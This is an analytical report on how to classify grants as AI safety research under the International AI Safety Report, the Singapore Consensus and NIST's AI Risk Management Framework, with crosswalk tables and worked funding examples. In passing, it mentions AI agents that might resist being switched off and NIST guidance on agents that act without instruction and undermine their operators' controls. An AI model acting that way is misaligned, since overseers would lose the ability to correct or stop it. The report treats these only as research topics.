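Fairness had already become somewhat less prominent before 2026. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) had separate sections on methods for fairness (5.4) and privacy (5.5). The January 2025 report covered fairness methods in its section on bias as a risk, and of the two, only privacy still had its own section in the chapter on methods.

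### The glossary definition of safety

The Report's 2025 glossary defines the safety of an AI system as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs". Its examples of what to avoid are giving users dangerous information, being open to nefarious use, and having costly malfunctions in high-stakes settings. Neither edition of the Singapore Consensus offers a usable definition of "safe".

The definition is broad enough to include most trustworthy-AI research, since a discriminatory answer and a reply that reveals someone's medical history are both harmful outputs. The examples suggest a narrower scope, closer to weapons instructions and expensive failures. Two coders could therefore use the same entry to reach opposite decisions about a bias grant. The section on bias, which places biased outputs among malfunctions, is better evidence of what the writers meant to include.

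The glossary is more useful for robustness, which it defines as behaving safely in a wide range of circumstances. A project that keeps a model's test scores steady when images are blurred would ordinarily count as robustness research, but under this definition it counts only if the model's errors could harm someone.

### From a risk to a research topic

The Report's lists of evidence gaps are the closest it comes to a research agenda. The 2025 edition names such gaps in the hope of spurring further research, and the 2026 edition lists them in each section. A component can therefore count as a "research topic" if the Report reviews methods for improving it or names the lack of good methods as a gap, but neither is a recommendation to fund the work.

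A grant to reduce hallucination, in which a model makes up facts, is easy to classify because the coder can match its aim directly to a risk in both editions. Section 2.2.1 of the 2025 edition lists hallucination first among reliability issues, with the example of legal briefs that cite nonexistent court cases. Section 3.4.1 reviews possible remedies, such as letting a model consult a database, checking its claims one at a time or measuring its confidence. The main evidence gap on reliability is how well existing remedies work. The 2026 edition has a section on "reliability challenges", and the executive summary again lists fabricated information as the first failure.

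A grant on explainability fits the report only indirectly, because neither edition lists unexplained decisions as a risk. The 2025 edition covers the topic mainly in its chapter on safeguards (3.4.2), in a passage on explaining why AI systems act as they do. The International AI Safety Report says there that explanations are useful for diagnosing harms, evaluating capabilities and working out who is accountable, but warns that a model's account of its own decision can mislead and that other methods give only a partial understanding. To count the grant, a coder has to accept that better explanations would reduce some listed harm, and the report says that researchers still need to show how useful the methods are.

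A codebook can accept any work on a safeguard that the Report describes, or it can also require the abstract to connect the work to a listed risk, for example by using explanations to find bias, which the 2025 edition discusses in section 2.2.2. The first rule is easier to apply and gives a larger total. The second depends partly on how researchers write their abstracts, which may differ between teams doing the same work.

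A codebook that links risks to research also needs a limit on which remedies count as safety research. The 2025 section on the environment discusses dry cooling for power plants and hydrogen plasma cooling for data centres as ways to save water or energy. If every remedy for a listed risk counted, a mechanical engineer's grant for cooling equipment would be classified as AI safety. The codebook can exclude such grants by requiring that the researchers study an AI system, change one, or examine how people use it. The grants on hallucination, explainability and bias meet this requirement.

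Matching words can also mislead a coder about security. The Report's sections on cyber offence and cyberattacks are about people using AI to break into computers. "Security" as a component of trustworthy AI means protecting the AI system itself, which the Report covers in its chapter on safeguards.

### Placement codes for each edition

The 2026 codes below are based on that edition's table of contents, statement of scope and executive summary. Section numbers refer to the edition named at the top of each column.

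| Component | January 2025 edition | February 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Research topic (2.2.1, 3.4.1) | Research topic (2.2.1, 3.3) |
| Robustness | Research topic (3.4.1) | Research topic (3.3) |
| Safety, in NIST's sense | Research topic (2.1.4, 2.2.3, 3.4.1) | Research topic (2.1.4, 2.2.2, 3.3) |
| Security | Research topic (3.4.1, 3.4.3) | Research topic (3.3, 3.4) |
| Transparency | Implied (3.4.2, 3.4.3) | Implied (3.1, 3.5) |
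| Accountability | Implied (3.4.2, 3.4.3) | Not named |
| Explainability | Research topic (3.4.2) | Implied (3.1, 3.3) |
| Interpretability | Research topic (3.4.1, 3.4.2) | Implied (3.1, 3.3) |
| Privacy | Research topic (2.3.5, 3.4.3) | Not named |
| Fairness | Research topic (2.2.2) | Not named |

The first four components keep the same code. The second key update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a shorter document on technical safeguards, came out between the two editions, in November 2025. The title of its methods section already included reliability and the prevention of misuse, the aims that the 2026 edition also attaches to safeguards.

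Interpretability is coded "research topic" in 2025 because the report says nobody yet knows whether studying a model's internal workings will help much with training and testing, and names this as an evidence gap. The 2026 executive summary says these workings are still poorly understood and presents this as an obstacle to managing risk. The 2026 code is "implied" because a reader can reasonably infer work on this obstacle from the summary. A coder who finds specific methods for interpreting or explaining models in section 3.3 should raise the code.

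Transparency is "implied" in both columns because both editions discuss ways to recognise AI-generated content, which tell people something about an output. The 2025 edition also suggests dashboards showing people how AI companies use their personal data. The 2026 edition adds that developers have reasons to keep important information private, but company secrecy is a separate issue from what users can learn about a system.

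The 2026 code for accountability is the most debatable. The chapter on risk management includes incident reporting, which could help establish who was responsible for a failure. However, the executive summary presents incident reporting as a way to gather evidence, and the statement of scope lists accountability among the broader concerns that other assessments consider. "Not named" fits the text better, though a coder could defend "implied".

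### One bias grant, two codes

Suppose a university receives a $600,000 grant to study why large language models respond differently to African American Vernacular English than to Standard American English, and to develop a training method that eliminates the difference. The grant concerns general-purpose AI, so it falls within the scope of both editions of the International AI Safety Report.

Section 2.2.2 of the 2025 edition reports recent evidence of this kind of dialect bias and lists changing the training process as one of three approaches to reducing bias. Under that edition, all $600,000 therefore counts as safety research.

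The 2026 edition has no section on bias, so the grant is coded "not named" and the amount that counts falls to zero. There is some case for coding it under reliability, since a model that serves some speakers badly isn't doing its job consistently, and the 2025 edition's list of reliability problems includes failures to reflect "unbiased knowledge". But a footnote in the 2026 edition specifically identifies bias as part of the earlier scope, so counting it under another heading would override the decision to drop it.

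If the same researchers had described their project as preventing dialect speakers from getting wrong medical advice, the case for reliability would be much stronger. The effect of the 2026 change will therefore depend partly on how applicants present their work.

The two results are easy to explain for a single grant, but they can create a false trend in a time series. For example, a funder might spend $7 million a year on research into the reliability and robustness of large language models, and $3 million on research into their bias and privacy. An analyst who classifies each year's awards by that year's edition would report $10 million for 2025 and $7 million for 2026, an apparent 30% cut even though the funder's spending hasn't changed.

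The 2026 edition also has a section on human autonomy, which has no counterpart in the 2025 contents. A study of whether companion apps make users lonelier fits that section. An analyst who switches to the 2026 edition can lose bias grants from the count and gain autonomy grants in the same year, and the total may hide both changes.

Coding every year under one edition removes the false trend, but the choice of edition can still affect whether a real trend appears. If the funder doubles its spending on bias and privacy to $6 million, the total rises from $10 million to $13 million under the 2025 edition but stays at $7 million under the 2026 edition. An analyst with time can code all the awards under both editions and publish two series, listing the amounts for bias and privacy separately so that readers can see the source of the difference.

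## How the NIST framework places safety among seven characteristics of trustworthy AI

The NIST framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including safety and fairness. The dialect-bias grant falls outside the 2026 International AI Safety Report but fits the NIST framework under fairness. Whether it counts as safety research depends on whether the analyst takes "safety" to mean just one of these characteristics or all seven.

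NIST released version 1.0 of the framework on 26 January 2023. According to NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), Part 1 covers risks, the intended readers and the seven characteristics. Part 2, the "Core", sets out four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) that an organisation can use to handle risks. A grant classifier mostly needs Part 1.

### The seven definitions

| Characteristic | What NIST means by it | A project that would match |
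|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Objective evidence shows that the system meets the requirements of its intended use, and it keeps performing as required for a given time under given conditions | Testing whether a sepsis alarm still works in hospitals that supplied none of its training data |
| Safe | Under defined conditions, the system does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment | A mechanism that stops a warehouse robot when a person comes too close |
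| Secure and resilient | Protections keep out unauthorised access and use, and the system withstands unexpected events or fails gracefully | Preventing attackers from copying a model through its public interface |
| Accountable and transparent | People who interact with the system can get information about it and its outputs | A standard record of where a model's training data came from |
| Explainable and interpretable | People can get an account of the mechanisms behind the system's operation, and of what its outputs mean given its purpose | The DePaul project on explaining diagnoses to radiologists |
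| Privacy-enhanced | Anonymity, confidentiality and control over personal information guide the system's design | Training a model on patient records without exposing any patient |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | The organisation addresses equality and equity, including harmful bias and discrimination | The dialect-bias grant |

NIST took its definitions of reliability, accuracy, robustness and safety from a single technical specification by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. The definition of "safe" is general enough to apply to a lift or a boiler as well as an AI system.

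The NIST framework does not define accountability. It states that trustworthy AI depends on accountability, which presupposes transparency, and then defines transparency. A coder who needs a rule for classifying accountability grants has to write one.

The NIST framework also has no separate characteristic for robustness, which it places with accuracy under "valid and reliable". A codebook's separate entry for robustness therefore has to be split, with research on changing conditions going under "valid and reliable" and research on deliberate attacks under "secure and resilient".

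NIST also distinguishes transparency, explainability and interpretability, which abstracts often confuse. If a bank uses a model to refuse a loan, transparency lets the applicant find out what happened, explainability shows how the model reached its decision, and interpretability lets the applicant understand why it made that decision and what the decision means for them.

The fairness entry covers more than debiasing algorithms. NIST describes bias in datasets, organisations and society; statistical bias, which often comes from unrepresentative samples; and bias in how people think about a system's output. A study of how judges misread risk scores would therefore count as work on bias in NIST's sense, even if it didn't involve the software. NIST adds that a system can still be unfair after its biases are reduced, for instance because people with disabilities can't use it. A grant on making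 an AI system accessible would therefore also match the fairness entry.

### Validity as the base

NIST's diagram of the characteristics shows "valid and reliable" as the base for the others, because NIST considers it a necessary condition of trustworthiness. It shows "accountable and transparent" as a vertical box because that characteristic relates to all the others.

This diagram shows validity as the base for safety, but that isn't enough to classify research on validity as safety research. Privacy and fairness have the same base, so by the same reasoning every validity grant would also count as a privacy grant and a fairness grant. A necessary condition for something also needn't be part of it, just as a hospital's foundations are necessary but aren't counted as medical spending.

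Counting all seven characteristics creates another problem because the base includes validity, and accuracy contributes to validity. A project to raise a tumour detector's accuracy from 91% to 93% would therefore match the framework with no further argument. NIST has no equivalent of the Singapore Consensus's rule against research that only makes AI more powerful, because a company deciding whether to trust a tumour detector would care about its accuracy. Without an added test, an analyst could count much of applied machine learning as trustworthy-AI research.

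### The trade-offs NIST admits

NIST warns that the characteristics can conflict. Accuracy can conflict with robustness or interpretability, and interpretability can conflict with privacy. When data are sparse, protecting privacy can also reduce accuracy, which in turn affects fairness.

That last conflict can arise when a hospital protects its patients' privacy by adding random noise to its statistics. Suppose the noise means that any count may be off by five. In a group of 1,000 patients, an error of five changes a disease rate by half a percentage point. In a group of 20, it changes the rate by 25 points. A model that learns from these figures will serve the small group worse, so protecting privacy has made it less fair.

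NIST offers no formula for settling such conflicts. Analysis can show that a trade-off exists, but the choice depends on the values at stake in each setting. Organisations should make that choice openly and be able to justify it. NIST also cautions that working on the characteristics one at a time will not ensure that a system is trustworthy.

In a grant count, spending on two characteristics measures effort, and the benefits need not add up. A project on the conflict between privacy and fairness belongs under both characteristics, but its money counts only once. A count of the "safe" characteristic alone would exclude this project unless its researchers also addressed a danger to life, health, property or the environment.

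### What the narrow reading includes

The narrow NIST reading counts only work on the characteristic called "safe". NIST's suggested methods include rigorous simulation, testing in the setting where people will use the system, and real-time monitoring. They also include being able to shut down or modify a system, or have a person step in, when it departs from its expected behaviour. A grant for an off-switch for AI agents could qualify, and the Singapore Consensus includes the same kind of work in its area on control.

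Most other trustworthy-AI research falls outside the "safe" characteristic. Hallucination belongs under "valid and reliable", jailbreaks and data poisoning under "secure and resilient", and the study of a network's internal workings under "explainable and interpretable". Bias and privacy each have their own characteristic.

The words "under defined conditions" further narrow what counts as "safe". NIST covers unanticipated uses in its definition of robustness, which includes minimising potential harm to people in unexpected settings. A project on how AI agents behave in situations their designers did not foresee therefore fits robustness better than "safe", although many researchers would call it a central safety problem.

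Research on misuse could be classified under either safety or resilience. If a project studies whether a chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon, the danger is to human life, which suggests "safe". But NIST mentions "abuse or misuse" of a model in its entry on resilience, so a coder could put the project there, and the narrow count would exclude it. Classifying these projects by the harm they address is the better rule, because NIST defines "safe" by what a system could endanger.

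Even the narrow reading of "safe" can cover many medical projects, because its definition includes danger to health. NIST also advises safety specialists to learn from healthcare and transport. A misread scan can endanger a patient, so one coder could mark the DePaul award as "safe" while another marks it only as "explainable and interpretable". By the first coder's reasoning, almost any project on diagnosis would count as "safe". Under a tighter rule, a project would count only if the researchers aim to prevent a dangerous outcome, for example by having the system pass uncertain scans to a radiologist.

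Even with that rule, an analyst could count a cancer-screening project and leave out a project to stop attackers from hijacking a chatbot. The Singapore Consensus and the International AI Safety Report would give nearly the opposite result, because both cover only general-purpose AI, including attacks on it.

### What the broad reading includes

Under the broad NIST reading, work on any of the seven characteristics counts, so nearly every component of trustworthy AI qualifies. The DePaul award, the Utah project on interpretable and reliable medical imaging and the dialect-bias grant all count. The excluded work is mostly research that trustworthy-AI programmes fund alongside their main subject, such as making training more efficient.

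The broad reading still leaves gaps, because all seven characteristics describe a system or how people run it. A study of how AI changes employment across an economy matches none of them, yet the International AI Safety Report has a section on the labour market. Much of the research on forecasting future models' capabilities also matches none, although the Singapore Consensus covers risk forecasting. An analyst therefore can't assume that the broad reading includes every grant the other two documents would include.

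### What the text supports

The case for the narrow reading rests largely on NIST's choice of words. In the chapter on trustworthiness, NIST uses "AI safety" only in the entry on the "safe" characteristic, and uses "trustworthy" for the whole set of characteristics. It compares privacy with "safety and security", treating the three as separate. Its definition of "safe" does not mention discrimination.

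Supporters of the broad reading can point to NIST's reasons for listing the characteristics. NIST says that making AI more trustworthy can reduce negative risks, and that neglecting the characteristics can raise the likelihood and size of harm. It considers a highly secure but unfair system undesirable, and writes that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". If AI safety research is the study of how AI causes harm and how to prevent it, research on any of the seven characteristics qualifies.

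That last step needs a definition of safety research from another source, because NIST doesn't provide one. NIST defines "safe" as a condition that a system should meet. That doesn't imply that only research on that condition is safety research, just as a definition of a healthy person doesn't settle which projects count as medical research. The broad reading also needs an outside definition, because NIST presents the seven characteristics as parts of trustworthiness and never as parts of safety.

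Going by the wording alone, the narrow reading better fits what NIST calls "safety", while the broad reading better fits what NIST wants organisations to manage. Neither gives an analyst a definition of safety research that she can attribute to NIST. She can therefore accurately report "grants for research on NIST's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI" or "grants for research on the characteristic that NIST calls safe", but not "AI safety research, as NIST defines it".

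### What the framework lacks for this purpose

The NIST framework has no criterion for separating general-purpose AI from other systems. An analyst who wants a figure for research on general-purpose AI has to borrow a criterion from another document and say so, because the count is no longer based on the NIST framework alone.

NIST also relies on the organisations it addresses to know what their system is for. It says that the seven characteristics rarely all apply in every setting, that developers and deployers may view the same characteristic differently, and that people must use judgement to set the metrics and thresholds. A mathematician who proves limits on the robustness of neural networks may have no deployment in mind, so a coder can identify the property she studies but can't apply the rest of NIST's advice.

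Because the framework is about managing systems, it also covers work that isn't research. A company that keeps better records of its training data makes its system more transparent, and a hospital that trains staff to use a diagnostic tool makes the tool safer to use. A grant for either would match the framework's text, so the analyst needs a separate rule that a grant must fund finding something out or developing a method.

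The framework does not set a research agenda. NIST planned to list priority research in a separate roadmap, with contributions from outside the agency, intended to enhance the framework. An analyst who wants evidence of NIST's research priorities should cite the roadmap, because the order and length of the framework's entries on the seven characteristics do not indicate their priority.

For the same reason, the placement codes work poorly for the NIST framework. "Research topic" does not fit any component because the framework has no research agenda. "Harm only" does not fit a property such as transparency, which NIST presents as a goal. "Not named" is wrong because NIST discusses all ten components. A comparison table can instead list the characteristic to which each component belongs, such as "valid and reliable" for robustness.

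### The generative AI profile

NIST supplements the framework with "profiles", which apply it to a particular technology or setting. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, the agency's main page on the subject, dates the profile for generative AI (AI that produces content such as text or images) to 26 July 2024. NIST intends the profile to help organisations identify risks unique to generative AI and choose actions to manage them.

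The profile adds a list of risks and leaves the seven characteristics in the framework unchanged. According to *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, an unsigned online summary, the list has 12 entries:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information
- confabulation, meaning that a model makes things up
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
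- environmental impacts
- harmful bias
- human-AI configuration, meaning how people and systems work together
- information integrity
- information security
- intellectual property
- obscene or degrading content
- the value chain and the integration of components from different suppliers

This list is closer to the other two documents. Information about weapons has its own entry, so an analyst no longer has to choose between "safe" and "secure and resilient" when classifying research on whether chatbots help people build weapons. The list also covers only generative AI, which excludes credit-scoring models and most diagnostic classifiers. Generative AI is still not the same as general-purpose AI, since a model that only generates pictures of furniture is generative but has a narrow purpose.

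The profile leaves open whether bias is part of safety. It lists harmful bias alongside weapons information, so the dialect-bias grant, which concerns a large language model, fits the profile as well as it fits the framework. An analyst who counted every listed risk as safety would also include intellectual property and environmental impacts. Loss of control, which the Singapore Consensus and the International AI Safety Report both cover, is not among the 12 headings. Research on whether an AI agent might resist being switched off would fit better under the framework's entry on "safe", which mentions shutting systems down.

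On 7 April 2026, NIST released a concept note for a further profile, on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, which would guide operators to specific risk management practices. These operators use many narrow systems, for instance to predict electricity demand, so the profile is unlikely to move the framework towards general-purpose AI.

NIST has also published guidance, separate from the framework, on the behaviour of advanced AI agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices that NIST issued with two US security agencies. They cover incidents during training and evaluation in which agents act without instruction and undermine their operators' controls. A coder who treats this guidance as part of the 2023 framework would overstate how much the framework covers loss of control.

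### The revision

NIST is revising the framework on orders from the White House. According to NIST's website, the AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 directed the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The law firm Paul Hastings lists the recommendation under the plan's heading on free speech and American values. The plan did not specifically call for removing the fairness characteristic.

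FedScoop, a government technology news site, quoted a senior official who called DEI the "main" target. The official was discussing a different part of the policy, under which agencies would buy AI only from developers free of ideological bias, so the remark is weak evidence of what will happen to the framework.

The 2023 wording gives a better idea of what is at risk. Neither the executive summary nor the chapter on trustworthiness mentions misinformation or climate change. The chapter's most exposed passage on DEI is the opening of the fairness entry, where NIST describes fairness as including concerns for "equality and equity". The executive summary also refers to "inequitable" outcomes.

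NIST could delete only these words. The entry would still cover harmful bias and discrimination, so the dialect-bias grant would still match. NIST could also keep the characteristic and change what "bias" means. FedScoop reported that an executive order accompanying the plan gives the administration's definition of "unbiased AI" for models that the government uses. If NIST adopted a definition centred on political slant, a study of chatbots that favour one political party would fit the revised entry better than a study of dialect. Or NIST could drop fairness, which would leave six characteristics and take bias grants out of the broad reading.

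The narrow reading would still hold after all three changes, because none of them alters the definition of "safe". That definition mentions danger to the environment, but NIST took it from an international specification, and removing references to climate change wouldn't require NIST to rewrite it.

ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026) reports that in February 2026 nine business associations, including the American Bankers Association and the Business Software Alliance, wrote to the Department of Commerce, NIST's parent department. They asked officials to preserve the framework's "core structure and functions" and described the coming changes as "targeted modifications". This suggests a limited revision, but the description comes from groups that want one. Officials could also keep the four functions in Part 2 and still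 cut a characteristic from Part 1.

As of mid-November 2026, NIST appears to have published neither a new version of the framework nor a draft of one. Its pages on the framework still carried notices in the summer that a revision was in progress. Whether the revision will keep the fairness characteristic is therefore unknown. Until a new version appears, the 2023 text, with all seven characteristics, remains current.

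The new version may also have a different name. According to ExecutiveGov, a recent executive order directs agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications and in documents that a statute does not govern. NIST's topic page on AI is now called *Super intelligence* (2017), although its menu still listed the "AI Risk Management Framework" when the agency changed the page on 30 September 2026. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on machine learning systems under the new label, with comments open until 18 December. That draft is separate from the framework, but a coder could use its categories to sort grants within "secure and resilient". Congress called for the framework in a law that uses the older term, so the old name might stay. An analyst checking for a new version should search for both names.

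NIST warns that it may update the framework's web pages as it releases new versions. A reader who follows a link in 2027 could find six characteristics instead of the seven the analyst counted. The analyst should cite "AI RMF 1.0 (2023)", keep a copy of the text, and record how she interpreted it.

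## Where the three documents agree, and whether a list of priorities can set a boundary

An analyst who wants to compare the three documents needs a crosswalk, a table that matches the categories of one document to those of another. NIST has prepared several for its risk framework, and they show the choices the analyst will face.

### How official crosswalks work

The closest model for this comparison is a table NIST published with the framework in January 2023. Its rows are NIST's seven characteristics, and its columns are four other texts: the OECD's recommendation on AI, the EU's AI Act (then a proposal), a US executive order on trustworthy AI in federal agencies, and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The cells quote the other texts, so a reader can look up the words and disagree with the match. Some matches are not very informative. For the executive order, NIST entered the phrase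 "lawful and respectful of our Nation's values" under both privacy and fairness, which helps a reader find the passage but explains little about what the order requires.

In October 2023, NIST (2023) matched its AI framework to AI Verify, a testing framework from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The first item in NIST's "govern" function, which covers policies for managing AI risk, matches 17 entries in AI Verify under nine headings, including fairness, robustness and security. According to an explainer by the Future of Privacy Forum, the aim was to show users how adopting one framework can help them meet the criteria of the other. Such loose matching is useful to a company that wants credit for work it has already done, but it would be a mistake in a grant count, because a single study of corporate risk policies would be counted as fairness, robustness and security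 research all at once.

Terms also need to be matched before categories. Japan's AI Safety Institute produced a crosswalk of terms in April 2024 and one of concepts five months later. NIST's (2025) crosswalk between its generative AI profile and AI Verify uses "risk" for benefits as well as harms, while risk assessment in the Singapore Consensus covers only harm.

NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*, the agency's list of these tables, includes two warnings that an analyst could copy. Listing a crosswalk does not mean that NIST endorses the other document, or that either document covers everything in the other. NIST also labels its first crosswalk to an international risk standard "superseded" because a revised crosswalk came out in 2025. The list has no crosswalk to the Singapore Consensus or the International AI Safety Report, so the analyst has to build her own.

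### The crosswalk

The table below combines the codes from the sections on the individual documents. Some NIST characteristics join two components, such as explainability and interpretability, and those rows show the stronger of the two codes. The last three rows are harms that NIST doesn't list as characteristics, so "research topic" there means that the document covers work on measuring or preventing them. The NIST columns show whether work on the topic counts under each reading, because the placement codes don't suit a framework with no research agenda.

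| Topic | Consensus 2025 | Consensus 2026 | Report 2025 | Report 2026 | NIST, narrow | NIST, broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Research topic | Research topic | Research topic | Research topic | No | Yes |
| Safe | Research topic | Research topic | Research topic | Research topic | Yes | Yes |
| Secure and resilient | Research topic | Research topic | Research topic | Research topic | No | Yes |
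| Accountable and transparent | Implied | Implied | Implied | Implied | No | Yes |
| Explainable and interpretable | Research topic | Research topic | Research topic | Implied | No | Yes |
| Privacy-enhanced | Harm only | Harm only | Research topic | Not named | No | Yes |
| Fair | Harm only | Harm only | Research topic | Not named | No | Yes |
| Loss of control | Research topic | Research topic | Research topic | Research topic | Partly | Partly |
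| Malicious use | Research topic | Research topic | Research topic | Research topic | Partly | Yes |
| Effects on society | Research topic | Research topic | Research topic | Research topic | No | Partly |

The choice of rows favours NIST. Seven of the ten are its own headings, so it is certain to match all seven under the broad reading. If the rows were instead the seven policy areas in the 2026 Consensus, such as child safety and open-weight models, none would match a NIST characteristic by name, and NIST would look like the document with the gaps.

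Cells are marked "partly" where only some of the research on a topic fits. NIST's "safe" characteristic covers off-switches for AI agents, but none of the seven characteristics covers forecasts of loss of control. Research on whether chatbots help people build weapons counts under the narrow reading, while research on political manipulation generally doesn't. NIST's entry on fairness covers a study of whether chatbots widen existing disparities, but no entry covers a study of total employment.

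### What the table shows

All four editions of the Consensus and the Report treat reliability, safety in NIST's sense, security, loss of control and malicious use as research topics. Only the "safe" row counts in every column. For example, a grant to stop a language-model agent from injuring workers when it controls factory equipment would count in every column, because it concerns a general-purpose system and a danger to life.

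The classification of privacy and fairness varies most between documents. They count under the broad NIST reading and the 2025 Report, appear only as harms in both editions of the Consensus, and are absent from the 2026 Report. Accountability and transparency get the same weak code in all four editions, so a large total for their row would depend on coders' inferences.

The choice of edition matters more for the Report, where three of ten codes change between 2025 and 2026, than for the Consensus, where none do. The Consensus codes stay the same partly because the table merges components. The 2026 Consensus no longer has an entry on explainability, but it has one on interpretability, so the row that combines them is still coded "research topic".

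### Why the documents disagree

The codes describe topics but not the type of AI system, which causes some of the largest disagreements. An analyst who used the table without the scope condition would mistakenly count the DePaul award under the Consensus.

A second cause is that some documents start from harms and others from properties. NIST's characteristics are qualities a system should have, while the Report's risk sections cover things that could go wrong. A study of loneliness among users of companion apps starts from a harm and matches no NIST characteristic. NIST mentions "human autonomy", the title of the relevant Report section, but in its entry on privacy, where it concerns things like freedom from intrusion. A project to design clearer explanations of a model's outputs improves a property, but the Report has no risk section on unexplained decisions. The same difference explains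 the "harm only" code for privacy in the Consensus.

NIST and the Consensus disagree over accountability because they treat policy research differently. NIST's entry on accountability includes governing structures and organisational practices that reduce harm, so a study of how companies assign responsibility would fit. The Consensus excludes policy research, though the boundary isn't sharp. One of the priorities Bengio and colleagues list for 2026 is studying why organisations fail to apply safeguards they already have, which is closer to management research than to computer science.

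An analyst can find which cause produced a disagreement by changing one feature of a grant and coding it again. If the DePaul researchers were explaining the answers of a general chatbot, their project would match the 2025 Consensus, so the type of system causes that disagreement. If the dialect-bias grant studied a hiring tool instead of a language model, it would still match NIST's fairness entry and still not match the 2026 Report, though for two reasons instead of one.

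### No single scale from narrow to broad

Only the two NIST readings are nested, because "safe" is one of the seven characteristics, so any grant that counts under the narrow reading also counts under the broad one. The three documents are not nested in this way, so the analyst cannot report the narrowest total as a lower bound and the broadest as an upper bound.

Suppose a funder grants $4 million to stop warehouse robots from injuring workers, $5 million to defend chatbots against jailbreaks, and $3 million to study how chatbots affect employment. The robots run on narrow AI.

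- The narrow NIST reading counts the robots, for a total of $4 million.
- The broad NIST reading counts the robots and the jailbreaks, for $9 million.
- The Report, in either edition, counts the jailbreaks and the employment study, for $8 million.

The totals of $9 million and $8 million have only $5 million in common, even though they are close in size. The narrow NIST total is the smallest, but it is a lower bound only for the broad NIST reading, because none of its money appears in the Report's total.

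The Consensus and the Report also each cover some work that the other leaves out. Work on safeguards for AlphaFold 3 can be in scope for the 2026 Report but not for the Consensus. A field study of how chatbots affect users' privacy fits the 2026 Consensus but not the 2026 Report. The two editions of the Report differ in the same way, since the newer one drops bias and adds human autonomy.

### From "not a priority" to "not safety"

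A topic's presence on the 2026 Consensus's list of AI safety priorities is good evidence that it belongs to AI safety research, but its absence doesn't show that it falls outside the field. More than 100 experts agreed on the list, and it doesn't include methods for removing bias. That would justify excluding the dialect-bias grant only if the list were complete, and the Consensus doesn't claim that it is. Its stated aim was to identify priorities and "surface areas that require more investment".

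In the 2025 Singapore Consensus, Song and colleagues included an entry on corrigibility, which means ensuring that a powerful AI system lets authorised people change its goals or shut it down. The 2026 edition has no such entry. If leaving a topic out meant that it was outside the field, corrigibility would have stopped being AI safety research in July 2026, and few people on either side of the argument about bias would accept that.

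A topic can be missing for several reasons, and each supports a different conclusion.

The most obvious reason for a topic to be missing from a list of priorities is that experts consider it a low priority. They may think that it belongs to the field but already gets enough money, or that other problems are more urgent. An analyst who wants to know whether funding follows expert priorities should then leave the topic out, but one who wants to know how much money goes to the field should keep it in.

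A stated limit may also apply only to the document itself. The 2026 Consensus puts AI policy research "out of scope for this report". In 2025, Song and colleagues went further and wrote that technical solutions for general-purpose systems are not sufficient for "the overall safety of AI", so they evidently thought AI safety extended beyond what they had covered.

A document may omit a topic because another body covers it, which is the main reason the 2026 Report drops bias and privacy. The participants may also have disagreed about it. The Consensus was meant to record points of broad agreement among people from 13 countries, and NIST notes that perceptions of fairness differ among cultures. A topic on which people disagreed could therefore be left out even if they all thought it important, though there is no record of this happening with fairness.

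Maturity doesn't explain why the 2026 edition has no entry for bias. A research agenda might reasonably skip problems that researchers have mostly solved, but this one includes child safety and image-based abuse among its seven policy areas while calling the science "comparatively mature". Bias is the less mature topic, since the 2025 Report found no reliable method for removing it.

A better argument for giving omission some weight is that participants commented on the Consensus over several rounds, and if many of them had considered bias central, someone would probably have had it added. This is fair evidence that the group as a whole didn't see debiasing methods as a leading technical priority for general-purpose AI, but weak evidence about the boundary of the field, which nobody had asked them to draw. IMDA, for example, provided staff for the Consensus's secretariat and writing team,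 yet its own AI Verify framework has a section on fairness.

Inclusion is much stronger evidence than omission, because experts who put a topic on a list of AI safety priorities are directly asserting that it belongs to AI safety. The analyst can therefore use the Consensus to justify counting a jailbreak grant as safety research. If she excludes the bias grant, she should describe her total as "research matching the 2026 Singapore priorities" and avoid calling the remainder "non-safety research".

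### How much authority each process has

Of the three documents, the Report has the clearest link to governments. Countries and international organisations nominate its advisory panel, whose members are named publicly. The 2026 Report by Bengio and colleagues went first to outside specialists. A combined draft then went to the panel, senior advisers, and reviewers from about 30 civil society groups and 18 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But the panel gave only technical feedback, and the Report doesn't necessarily represent the views of the governments that nominated the panel's members. It therefore can't be cited as evidence that thirty governments say bias is not a safety issue.

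The Consensus came from people who attended a conference. Both editions name them, but neither explains how the organisers chose whom to invite. All 14 members of the 2026 steering committee work for organisations based in North America, China or Singapore. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that contributors from only some parts of the world drafted the text, in English. A different group might have ranked the topics differently and given more room to harms that fall mainly on people outside the countries where companies build leading models.

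Congress directed NIST to produce the framework, which makes it official but does not make its list of characteristics an expert finding. The White House has since ordered changes to the text, and if the revision drops fairness, it will be because the government told NIST to remove it.

Agreement between the Report and the Consensus is also weaker evidence than it seems. Bengio chairs the Report and sat on the committee for both editions of the Consensus. Mindermann was scientific lead of the 2025 Report and a lead writer of the 2026 Consensus. Casper, another lead writer of the Consensus, was in the writing group for both editions of the Report. The Consensus takes its definition of general-purpose AI from the Report and describes itself as a companion to it. When both documents put loss of control among the main risks, an analyst therefore has less support for that judgement than two independent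 sources would give.

The three documents draw on extensive knowledge of how AI systems fail, and the technical priorities they set out deserve weight. But expertise in machine learning doesn't settle whether "safety" should cover discrimination, because that depends partly on what the total for safety grants will be used for.

### The dispute over narrow and broad definitions

Both views appear in the forewords to the 2026 Report. Bengio defends its narrower scope by citing uncertainty at the frontier and the work of other bodies. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, writes that for India and the Global South, AI safety is "closely tied to inclusion", and he also raises fair access to computing power and data.

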